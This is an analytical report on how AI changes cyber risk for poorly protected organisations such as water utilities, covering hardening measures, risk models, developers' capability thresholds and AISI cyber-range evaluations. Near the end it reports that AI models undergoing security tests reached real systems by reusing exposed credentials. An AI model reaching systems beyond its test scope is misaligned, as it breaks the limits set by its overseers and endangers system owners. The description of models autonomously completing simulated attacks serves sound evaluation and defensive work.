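Murphy and Stone expect AI to help with inventories and with spotting intruders, and think defenders may eventually gain a decisive advantage there. But every organisation has its own mix of equipment, so somebody has to fit the tools to it, and organisations like Equifax struggle with that kind of project. They therefore first propose giving one senior person the authority to change security practices. They also want organisations to catalogue their systems, measure how long patches take, and check suppliers' security records before buying. They say governments should subsidise audits for small organisations and let people sue companies that negligently lose their data.

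### A shortage of help in October 2026

Murphy and Stone also warned that organisations that waited for a wave of attacks might find nobody to hire. This happened about a year later. Reuters surveyed 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October 2026, and most reported a sharp rise in breaches, often of 30% to 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). The chief executive of Sygnia, an Israeli firm that investigates break-ins, said that on 29 October alone it turned away as many victims as in the first half of the year.

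A moderate rise in attacks can leave many victims without help, because the firms that investigate attacks cannot quickly train more staff. Suppose these firms can handle 110 cases a month and normally receive 100. If cases rise by half, to 150, they have to refuse 40, or 27% of victims. They will probably serve existing customers first, so those they refuse will tend to be organisations that have never paid for security help.

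The survey is weaker evidence that trailing-edge organisations suffered most of the new attacks, because it covers only one month and the firms surveyed sell security services. Rapid7's cases rose 41% from a year earlier, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents, although Sophos billed 23% more hours. Huntress mainly protects small and medium-sized businesses, which Murphy and Stone would expect to be hit hard. But its customers already pay someone to watch their networks, so they may be better protected than most businesses of their size.

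Well-funded organisations were also victims. Hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on the day that Sygnia was refusing callers. The July attacks on water utilities did hit poorly resourced operators, but they seem to have required no AI. The prediction about scarce help has held up well so far, but the claim that AI harms weak organisations most has not yet been well tested.

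### Hardening that needs no new code

On 21 August 2026, CISA published guidance on reducing internet exposure. *Feds' Guidance on Reducing Internet Exposure* (gHale, 2026) lists its steps: find out what can be reached from the internet, remove internet access where it isn't needed, protect the rest, and check again regularly. Together with CISA's other advice, the guidance covers most of what a utility can do without new software for its controllers.

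| Measure | Failure it prevents | Cost to a small utility | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find forgotten connections | A modem nobody remembers stays open for years | Staff time and site visits | The utility and its contractors |
| Remove direct internet access | Strangers can send commands to a controller | Little, if nobody needs remote access | The utility, a contractor or the phone company |
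| Put a gateway in front | Remote users connect straight to a controller | Equipment, setup and regular patching | Usually a contractor |
| Change default passwords | Anyone with the manual can log in | A few hours of work | Whoever maintains the controllers |
| Separate networks | An intruder in the billing office reaches the pumps | Often new equipment and a redesign | A network engineer |
| Keep manual operation possible | Losing a controller stops the service | Training, drills and enough staff | The utility's managers |

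CISA offers to scan utilities' internet addresses, but a utility has to know which addresses to submit. A cellular modem's address belongs to the phone company, so a scan of the utility's own addresses will miss it. CISA therefore tells owners to also look for equipment that vendors or contractors may have connected. The utility's phone bill may be a better guide than a scan, but it won't show modems that a contractor pays for. A small utility probably has to ask every contractor for a list of the equipment they connected and then visit the sites.

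Operators can remove direct access to equipment and still keep remote access. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Warns Water Utilities*, quotes the agency as advising organisations to remove unnecessary remote access and secure the rest. An engineer who needs to check a distant well can connect through a gateway that requires a password and a second proof of identity, even if the controller behind it is too old to support either. For sites on mobile networks, CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) recommends a private connection, which takes the equipment off the public internet.

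A gateway has flaws of its own, and attackers often target such devices. Most utilities are still better off with one, because a gateway that its manufacturer still supports receives patches, and one gateway can protect many controllers. If equipment and installation cost, hypothetically, $3,000 per site, a city with 15 sites would pay $45,000. That is a lot for a small town, but probably much less than the cost of replacing the controllers.

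Changing passwords is the cheapest measure, but it does not protect a controller that accepts commands without a password. The new password must also reach everyone who legitimately needs it, or a contractor may be unable to get in during an emergency. For the screens through which operators run a plant, EPA and CISA's *Internet-Exposed HMIs Pose Cybersecurity Risks to Water and Wastewater Systems* (2024) advises disconnecting any that are exposed to the internet, or at least giving them a strong password if that is impossible.

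Separating networks helps against an intruder who starts in the office, for example by stealing a clerk's password. It would have done little in July, when attackers reached many controllers directly through their modems. A utility with both unseparated networks and exposed modems should deal with the modems first.

Manual operation matters when everything else has failed, and storage determines how much time staff have. If a tower holds a volume $V$ of water and the town uses $Q$ an hour, the supply lasts

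$$t = \frac{V}{Q}$$

hours without the pumps. The tower in Braham, Minnesota, usually holds enough for two days. When the city's well malfunctioned in July, staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, so residents never lost water, according to ASIS International's *OT Cybersecurity Experts Call for More Controls, Grants* (2026).

Staff have less time to respond when sewage pumps fail, because sewage keeps arriving. Suppose a city has 14 lift stations that each overflow after four hours without pumping, and a crew needs half an hour per station, including the drive. One crew would need seven hours for a full round, so the city needs at least two. A utility that has cut its staff to one crew because the pumps run automatically has lost this protection, perhaps without anyone intending to.

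Braham could recover quickly because it had a usable backup. CISA advises keeping a clean copy of each controller's program, and WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Alert Urging Water and Wastewater Utilities to Protect OT* adds that the contractor should not hold the only copy. If one contractor serves 20 utilities and they all lose their controllers on the same night, 19 will have to wait while the contractor restores the first.

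Little of this advice was new in August. CISA had published much the same list for industrial systems in May 2025, and WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing group, had circulated an earlier version of the exposure guidance. NIST has built and demonstrated secure remote-access designs that utilities can copy. One expert interviewed by SecureWorld said that fixing default passwords takes discipline and follow-through more than modern security investment. That is true, but follow-through takes staff time, and a utility with three employees may not have any to spare. Contractors may be the best people to reach, since one who installed the same weak design for 20 customers can correct it for all of them.

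### What AI could do for a small operator

AI could reduce the labour in several of these steps, but the evidence for each is uneven.

| Task | What people have shown | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Scanners identify many devices from their replies | AI that combines scans, bills and old records into one list |
| Tracing owners | Researchers have linked a few controllers to a likely owner by hand | AI that does this for thousands of controllers |
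| Reviewing settings | AI agents find and combine configuration mistakes in real attacks | A service that does the same for small utilities |
| Monitoring | Models detect attacks well in research tests | Reliable, affordable use in a plant without security staff |

Tracing the owners of exposed controllers looks promising because it mostly involves comparing public clues, such as a device's name, its location and a city's list of wells. Forescout's researchers did this for 15 controllers in one Minnesota city and still could not confirm the owner. An AI system could make the same comparison for every exposed controller in the country, but a person would have to call the utility to confirm each match. The resulting list would also be useful to attackers, so whoever compiled it would need to keep it secure.

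Using AI models to check settings for mistakes is also reasonable, since attackers' agents already look for them. A small operator could export its gateway's settings and ask a model which ones allow unauthorized access. The model needs no access to the live equipment, so a bad answer wastes time but does not shut equipment down.

A utility may not need AI for monitoring yet. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026), a post by a consultancy that advises industrial operators, describes an agent that tested its permissions 27 times in 23 seconds. A rule that sends an alert after ten attempts in a minute would catch that. AI will be more useful if attackers make their agents harder to detect. With or without AI, the utility needs someone available at any hour who can receive the alert and knows how to respond.

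Attackers can give an AI agent far more freedom than a utility can. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) makes the general point that defenders cannot use AI in the way attackers do. An attacker may still count an agent as successful if it fails in 190 of 200 networks or crashes a few machines along the way. A utility has only one water supply, and an AI system that made ten changes a week to the utility's controllers and got 99% of them right would still make about five wrong changes a year.

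Some of those mistakes would look just like an attack, because an AI system told to secure controllers would change their passwords and network addresses, as the July attackers did. Even scanning can be risky, because some old controllers crash when they receive unexpected requests. And an attacker who took over a tool that can change every controller could change them all too.

These risks are good reasons to limit AI at first to reading and recommending. It can monitor network traffic without sending anything, and propose a change for a person to approve. Staff can then test the change on a spare controller, save a backup, and apply it while someone is at the site and able to run the pump by hand. This gives up much of the speed that makes AI attractive, but speed hardly matters for a one-time job like removing an open modem.

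### Programmes that supply help

In August 2026 OpenAI and more than 100 other organisations warned that AI could speed up cyberattacks beyond defenders' ability to respond (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months*). Such an appeal may help to raise money and attention, but a utility needs someone to reconfigure its modem on site.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, aims its Fragile Foundations Sprint more directly at such operators. The project concerns "cyber-poor operators of life-safety critical functions", meaning organisations that people's lives depend on but that have little security capacity. Nick Leiserson, who leads the institute's cybersecurity centre, wrote in September about the danger to water, hospitals and energy. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, his testimony to two House subcommittees, Leiserson (2026)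 asked Congress to strengthen the institutions that respond to attacks.

Practical help for American water systems comes mainly from the government. The EPA, which regulates drinking water, runs a technical assistance programme and says that improvements often require new procedures instead of expensive equipment. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, has called for at least $3 billion over several years for a federal grant programme for state and local cybersecurity. According to ASIS International, she wants some of the money to pay for replacing old controls and for manual controls, physical safety mechanisms and regular drills. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) has also asked Congress for more support. In *Cyber chief* (2026), Britain's NCSC similarly blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed.

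How far $3 billion goes depends on how governments spend it. Split equally among the roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, it would give each $60,000 and leave nothing for schools, hospitals or police departments. It would go much further if governments protected exposed systems first. At an invented price of $3,000 per gateway, putting one in front of each of the country's roughly 40,000 exposed industrial hosts would cost $120 million, or 4% of the total. Finding the owners and enough people to do the work would be harder than paying for the gateways.

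### Do notifications and rules reduce exposure?

Censys says that telling owners about exposed devices can significantly reduce the risk, if the owners can be identified. The best evidence comes from experiments with a comparison group. After Heartbleed in 2014, Zakir Durumeric and colleagues emailed the contacts for about 150,000 vulnerable machines in two batches, so that they could compare owners who had been notified with those who had not. Notification increased patching by nearly 50%.

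In 2016 Frank Li and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the problem of exposed controllers. They notified thousands of organisations about several kinds of weakness, including exposed industrial systems. Detailed messages sent straight to a network's registered contact worked best and had a measurable effect, but most recipients did nothing, and reminders did not help. The result in 2014 may have been better because Heartbleed was famous and had a simple fix.

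Both experiments relied on registered contacts, so notification will probably be less effective for controllers on mobile networks, where that contact is the phone company. Phone companies could also give industrial customers private connections unless they ask for a public one. A few companies would then protect thousands of sites whose owners never read a warning. They would have to change existing connections gradually, since cutting one off without notice could leave a utility unable to monitor its pumps.

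Public warnings may also have some effect. The number of exposed Rockwell controllers fell after the federal warning of April 2026, but this is weak evidence that the warning worked, because the number had been falling for years and nobody knows how many owners would have disconnected their controllers anyway.

Censys mentions NIS2, an EU security law for essential services, as one possible factor in Europe's falling share of exposed industrial hosts, though its data do not establish the cause. Of the three countries behind most of the decline, Italy and Belgium had put NIS2 into national law by the October 2024 deadline, but France had not, so enforcement cannot easily explain the decline in France. French companies may have prepared early, or a few large operators may have reduced their exposure for other reasons. A better test would compare exposure in each country before and after its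 national law took effect.

The US government applies its strictest rules to its own agencies. In 2023 CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to take certain management systems off the public internet, or control access to them, within 14 days of discovering the exposure. After the July attacks, the head of an industry coalition called for a similar directive on industrial systems. Such a directive would not apply to a town's water plant, however, because CISA's directives bind only federal civilian agencies.

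In March 2023, the EPA tried to regulate cybersecurity at water plants by telling states to check it during their regular inspections. Three states and two water associations, including AWWA, challenged the rule in court, and the EPA withdrew it that October, a month before the attack on Aliquippa. AWWA has since supported a different model, in which an industry body would write the standards under federal oversight. An unfunded rule could also do harm if a small utility paid for an inspection out of its repair budget.

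The right to sue that Murphy and Stone propose would not help much here either. It covers lost personal data, but an attacker can stop a pump without taking any. If residents won damages from a city utility, they would fund those damages through their own water bills.

Product standards could remove some weaknesses without any effort by the operator, for example by requiring each device to have its own password. But they mainly affect new equipment, and controllers stay in service for decades. Standards for modems would take effect sooner, because owners have to replace modems when phone companies shut down the old networks they rely on, as American carriers did with 3G in 2022. A modem that refused incoming connections unless its owner allowed them would protect even a 20-year-old controller behind it.

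## Estimating AI-enabled risk from the baseline

Disconnecting a controller from the internet protects it from attackers with or without AI. A simple model shows roughly how much such measures matter once AI increases the number of attacks. Let $S$ be the number of systems attackers can reach, $a$ the chance that someone attacks a given system during a year, and $p$ the chance that the attack succeeds. The expected number of incidents in a year is

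$$R = S \times a \times p.$$

The table shows two cases with invented numbers. In the hardened case, operators have disconnected half the systems and protected the rest better. AI triples the number of attacks in both cases.

| Baseline | Reachable systems | Yearly chance of attack | Chance of success | Incidents without AI | Incidents with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10,000 | 1% | 30% | 30 | 90 | 60 |
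| Hardened | 5,000 | 1% | 10% | 5 | 15 | 10 |

The multiplier is the same, but AI adds six times as many incidents where the baseline is weak. More generally, if AI multiplies the number of attacks by $m$ and changes nothing else, the uplift is

$$U = (m-1)R_0,$$

where $R_0$ is the baseline risk. The hardened systems also suffer only 15 incidents with AI, half as many as the weak ones suffered without it. In this example, ordinary hardening more than offsets a tripling of attacks.

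### What the simple estimate leaves out

The model assumes that attackers do not react. If they have time for only a fixed number of attacks, they will attack the remaining systems more often once half are disconnected. The yearly chance of attack on each remaining system then doubles to 2%, and the hardened case has 10 incidents without AI and 30 with it. Hardening then cuts incidents to a third of their former number instead of a sixth.

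The expected number of incidents also does not show whether systems are likely to fail together. Suppose 500 contractors each look after 20 of the 10,000 systems and use one password for all 20. If each contractor has a 0.3% chance of losing its password to an attacker in a given year, the expected number of incidents is still 30. But about one year in five would have no incidents, and in each of the remaining years at least 20 systems would fail together.

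Severity matters too. If 89 of the 90 incidents cost $10,000 each and one costs $10 million, that one accounts for 92% of the harm. The number of incidents would barely change if AI made incidents that large twice as common.

AI can also change an attack's chance of success, and how much it can raise that chance depends on the target. If 90% of attacks already succeed, a higher success rate can increase successes by at most a ninth, but if only 1% succeed, it could in principle increase them many times over. AI therefore adds harm at weak targets mainly by increasing the number of attacks, while at strong targets it could also add harm by making each attack more likely to succeed.

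### Models that divide an attack into stages

Published models break the chance of success into smaller pieces that experts can estimate. The most detailed is by Murray and colleagues, in a project led by the non-profit SaferAI. For each of their nine kinds of attack, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself a product,

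$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n,$$

where each $p_i$ is the chance of getting through one stage after succeeding at the stages before it. The stages, such as gaining access or moving between machines, come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

Small gains at many stages compound. An attacker who must pass five stages, with a 50% chance at each, succeeds 3.1% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attacker succeeds 7.8% of the time, two and a half times as often. On a network where four of the stages present no obstacle, the same improvement raises the overall chance only from 50% to 60%.

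The researchers based the baseline on incident data, case studies and expert review. To estimate uplift, they asked cybersecurity experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI model able to solve a particular test problem. The problems came from the hacking exercises in Cybench and from BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws that companies had paid people to report. Nine of the 43 invited experts took part. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which required about 50 estimates from each expert. They then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts, and one human expert checked the results.

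The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the test problems became harder. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same figure for every level of AI capability. The simulated experts' chances of success were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the model multiplies these numbers, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

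With the AI of late 2025, estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for phishing. It fell for ransomware against large firms and for espionage by the most capable states. The drop is weak evidence that AI hinders those attackers, because Murray and colleagues attribute part of it to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than those in the baseline. In the ransomware scenarios, the numbers of attackers and successful attacks rose more for small firms than for large ones, as expected if AI helps most against weaker targets. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

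*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) estimates that giving the public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. The calculation starts from another group's estimate that cybercrime without AI costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Every dollar figure in the paper's model scales with this baseline, so uncertainty about the baseline alone produces a tenfold range in the added cost, from about $14 billion to $136 billion a year.

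Most of the other inputs are the paper's own assumptions, and the estimate counts no benefit to defenders. About 73% of the added harm comes from phishing and common malicious software, where defensive AI is most mature, according to the paper. If defenders prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion in added harm would remain. The calculation is still useful for finding which assumptions matter.

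*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends a more flexible tool, the Bayesian network. It is a diagram of linked variables, each with probabilities that depend on the variables leading to it, so new evidence about one changes the estimates for the others. It could show how a contractor's stolen password raises the risk at 20 utilities at once. Murray and colleagues already use a simple Bayesian network, but it cannot calculate how success at one stage changes the odds at any other. A fuller version would need many more estimates, and experts already disagree about the few they have made. The Berkeley researchers therefore suggest starting with small networks for narrow questions, such as phishing.

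### How AI developers define dangerous cyber capability

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks that define capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. The table summarises cyber thresholds that the Berkeley researchers and Anterola et al. collected from framework versions published between 2024 and early 2026.

| Company | What crosses the threshold | Comparison stated |
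|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level | Removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" | None |
| Google DeepMind | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | A world without generative AI |
| Amazon | Enabling a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate attacks through them | Other public research and tools |
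| Meta | Automatically breaking into a fully patched company network cheaply or quickly | Black-market prices |
| Magic | Making it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure | The cost without the model |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold since February 2026 | – |

Several companies' definitions name a point of comparison, but none gives a figure for the harm to expect without the model. Google DeepMind's definition comes closest to the idea of uplift, but an outsider could not use it to check whether a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, but its cyber threshold has no such date. An early draft of OpenAI's framework proposed a measurable test for cyber, a doubling of an operator's productivity on key tasks, but the company later dropped it.

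The Berkeley researchers also criticise companies for leaving words such as "meaningful" and "material" undefined and for emphasising new kinds of attack. Many thresholds refer to zero-days or well-protected networks. The attackers who locked American water utilities out of their pumps in July 2026 did not need zero-days or have to break into a well-protected network. A model might be unable to break into a hardened network and still help someone attack hundreds of open controllers, so a threshold designed for well-protected targets can miss much of the harm to poorly protected ones.

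In April 2026, whether a company had a cyber threshold affected its formal response to a model. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" and introduced safeguards and a programme of restricted access. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on a government test of automated attacks but triggered no cyber threshold, because Anthropic had dropped the cyber category from its framework two months earlier. Anthropic still restricted the model, but at its own discretion rather than under a prior commitment.

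Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard that would require a company to add safeguards once its model could complete that government test within a fixed computing budget. This would make companies easier to compare, but it would measure only the model, so someone would still have to estimate how many real networks resemble the test.

### Tests on simulated networks

The test comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that builds simulated networks, known as cyber ranges, and measures how far AI models can get in attacks on them without human help. Its best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

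| Range | Reported | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The May scores come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Anterola and colleagues, citing OpenAI, report two completions for GPT-5.5 instead of three. The difference hardly matters with so few attempts, since two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 3% to 56%.

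Models improved quickly on The Last Ones even before any of them finished it. With the same computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. AISI also found that giving models ten times as much computing improved their results by up to 59%, with no sign of a limit. An attacker needs money to buy more computing, but no extra skill. On shorter hacking tasks, AISI estimated in February that the length of task models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly a sixfold increase a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

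The first two ranges lacked important defences. According to AISI, nobody was monitoring the network, no security tools were in place to block the attack, and models were not penalised for setting off alerts. The attacker also started each attack with access to the network.

Zero Energy is a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route, so the two successful models had to find weaknesses that the designers did not intend. AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so the result shows what the models can do, which may be more than the public could get them to do. Britain's NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which calls for action because AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Zorz's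 *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the NCSC urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

### Which real targets the tests resemble

A result on an unwatched network says most about real networks that nobody watches. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5% chance of raising an alarm that staff acted on in time. The chance of finishing without being caught would be

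$$0.95^{32} \approx 19\%.$$

A model that always succeeded on the unmonitored cyber range would succeed about one time in five at a company with that level of monitoring, and every time at a similar company where nobody reads the alerts.

The Last Ones is therefore a reasonable guide to a small firm with an ordinary office network and no security staff, after accounting for the difficulty of getting in. If attackers get into 10% of the small firms they target, and a model completes 60% of the attacks it starts inside, 6% of attempts succeed. The range is a poor guide to a large bank whose staff monitor its systems day and night. Zero Energy is more informative for that kind of company, though one simulated network cannot represent the variety of real ones.

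An exposed pump controller can be much easier to attack than either of the first two ranges is to complete. GPT-4o's average of fewer than two steps out of 32 was therefore no reason to think a controller with a factory password was safe, since changing that password takes only one step.

Events outside the laboratory also suggest that some real systems are easier to breach than the simulated ones. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, while undergoing security tests, AI models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached real systems. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details.

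### Does a weak baseline limit AI's effect or multiply it?

People who expect little uplift can argue that AI cannot much improve an attacker's chances against a target that almost any attack would already defeat. If such targets have survived because nobody had a reason to attack them, making attacks easier will not create a reason. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) supports part of this argument, judging that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want. For a while, the timing of events also seemed to support it. Software companies were issuing record numbers of patches by September 2026, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

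The reply is that the ceiling limits the chance of success, not the number of attempts. In the example with 10,000 weak systems, 9,900 escape attack in a given year, so the number of attacks could grow a hundredfold. The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC has seen since September fits this reply.

Those who think weak security multiplies the danger also calculate the uplift as $(m-1)R_0$. But $m$ itself may be larger for weak targets, because one automated attack can work on thousands of them without adjustment. Richard Horne of the NCSC, who blames long-tolerated weaknesses, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

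One answer is that many weak systems are worth nothing to a criminal, even at a very low cost per attack. Another is that a weak baseline is the easiest kind to improve. In the worked example, hardening with measures that have existed for decades reduces the incidents with AI from 90 to 15. That is a good argument for hardening, but the danger falls only if operators act, and many have ignored the same advice for years.

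The two sides mainly disagree about $m$ for targets that attackers used to ignore. Comparing attack rates on small organisations before and after the new tools appeared, measured the same way, would help settle this, but counts of AI-assisted attacks alone would not.

### Attackers first, defenders later?

A third group expects the balance to change over time. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) argue that AI will probably help attackers more in the short term, but that a coordinated effort could eventually give defenders the advantage. They found that AI had affected attacks more than defence, and that its widespread use for sorting and fixing flaws had barely begun. Most AI attacks on software were still research demonstrations, while attacks on people, such as phishing and faked voices, were already common.

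Dave Chismon of the NCSC explains the delay with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. AI can solve a technical problem once it is good enough, but defenders still need a manager to approve an interruption to the service.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gave a more general argument in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They asked what happens when both sides invest more, and found that the extra effort can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Searching for flaws is a good example. In a simplified version, attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability $q$, independently of each other, and defenders fix whatever they find. The share of flaws that attackers can use is

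$$q(1-q).$$

As attackers and defenders both search more, the number of flaws known only to attackers rises until each side has found half the flaws, then falls towards zero. At first, most of the new flaws attackers find are ones defenders have missed, but eventually defenders have found nearly every flaw.

The argument assumes that a flaw is gone once defenders find it. If only a share $i$ of machines ever receive the fix, the share of flaws that attackers can use against an average machine is instead

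$$q(1-iq).$$

| Flaws each side finds | Usable if every machine gets the fix | Usable if half do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% |
| 90% | 9% | 50% |
| 99% | 1% | 50% |

If half the machines or fewer receive fixes, the advantage never shifts to defenders, however good the search for flaws becomes. The prediction that it will shift is therefore plausible for a browser that updates itself and much less so for controllers that never receive updates. The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is probably too pessimistic, since both sides will often find the same flaws if they use the same AI models. This overlap helps defenders only on machines that get the fix before an attack.

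Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that there is one answer to whether AI favors attackers or defenders. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considered how AI might change each. For example, attackers choose when and whom to attack, while defenders decide how their networks are built and can observe everything on them. A bank can make full use of the defensive advantages. A utility with three employees has the same advantages in principle but may have no one to watch the network, so AI could shift the balance in opposite directions for the two.

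Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University, has proposed using indicators of threat, vulnerability and consequence to judge whether defenders are gaining on attackers. If defenders are gaining, attackers should have to switch from easy methods to harder ones, easily exploited weaknesses should become rarer, and incidents should do less damage. The signs on threat are poor in late 2026, because AI agents were still getting in through default passwords and known flaws. The signs on vulnerability are mixed. Serious flaws had become hard to find in curl, but Qualys's customers left a larger share of known exploited flaws open after 28 days in 2025 than in 2024. Consequences are the hardest to judge, because no public data series records the harm from attacks consistently enough to compare 2026 with 2022.
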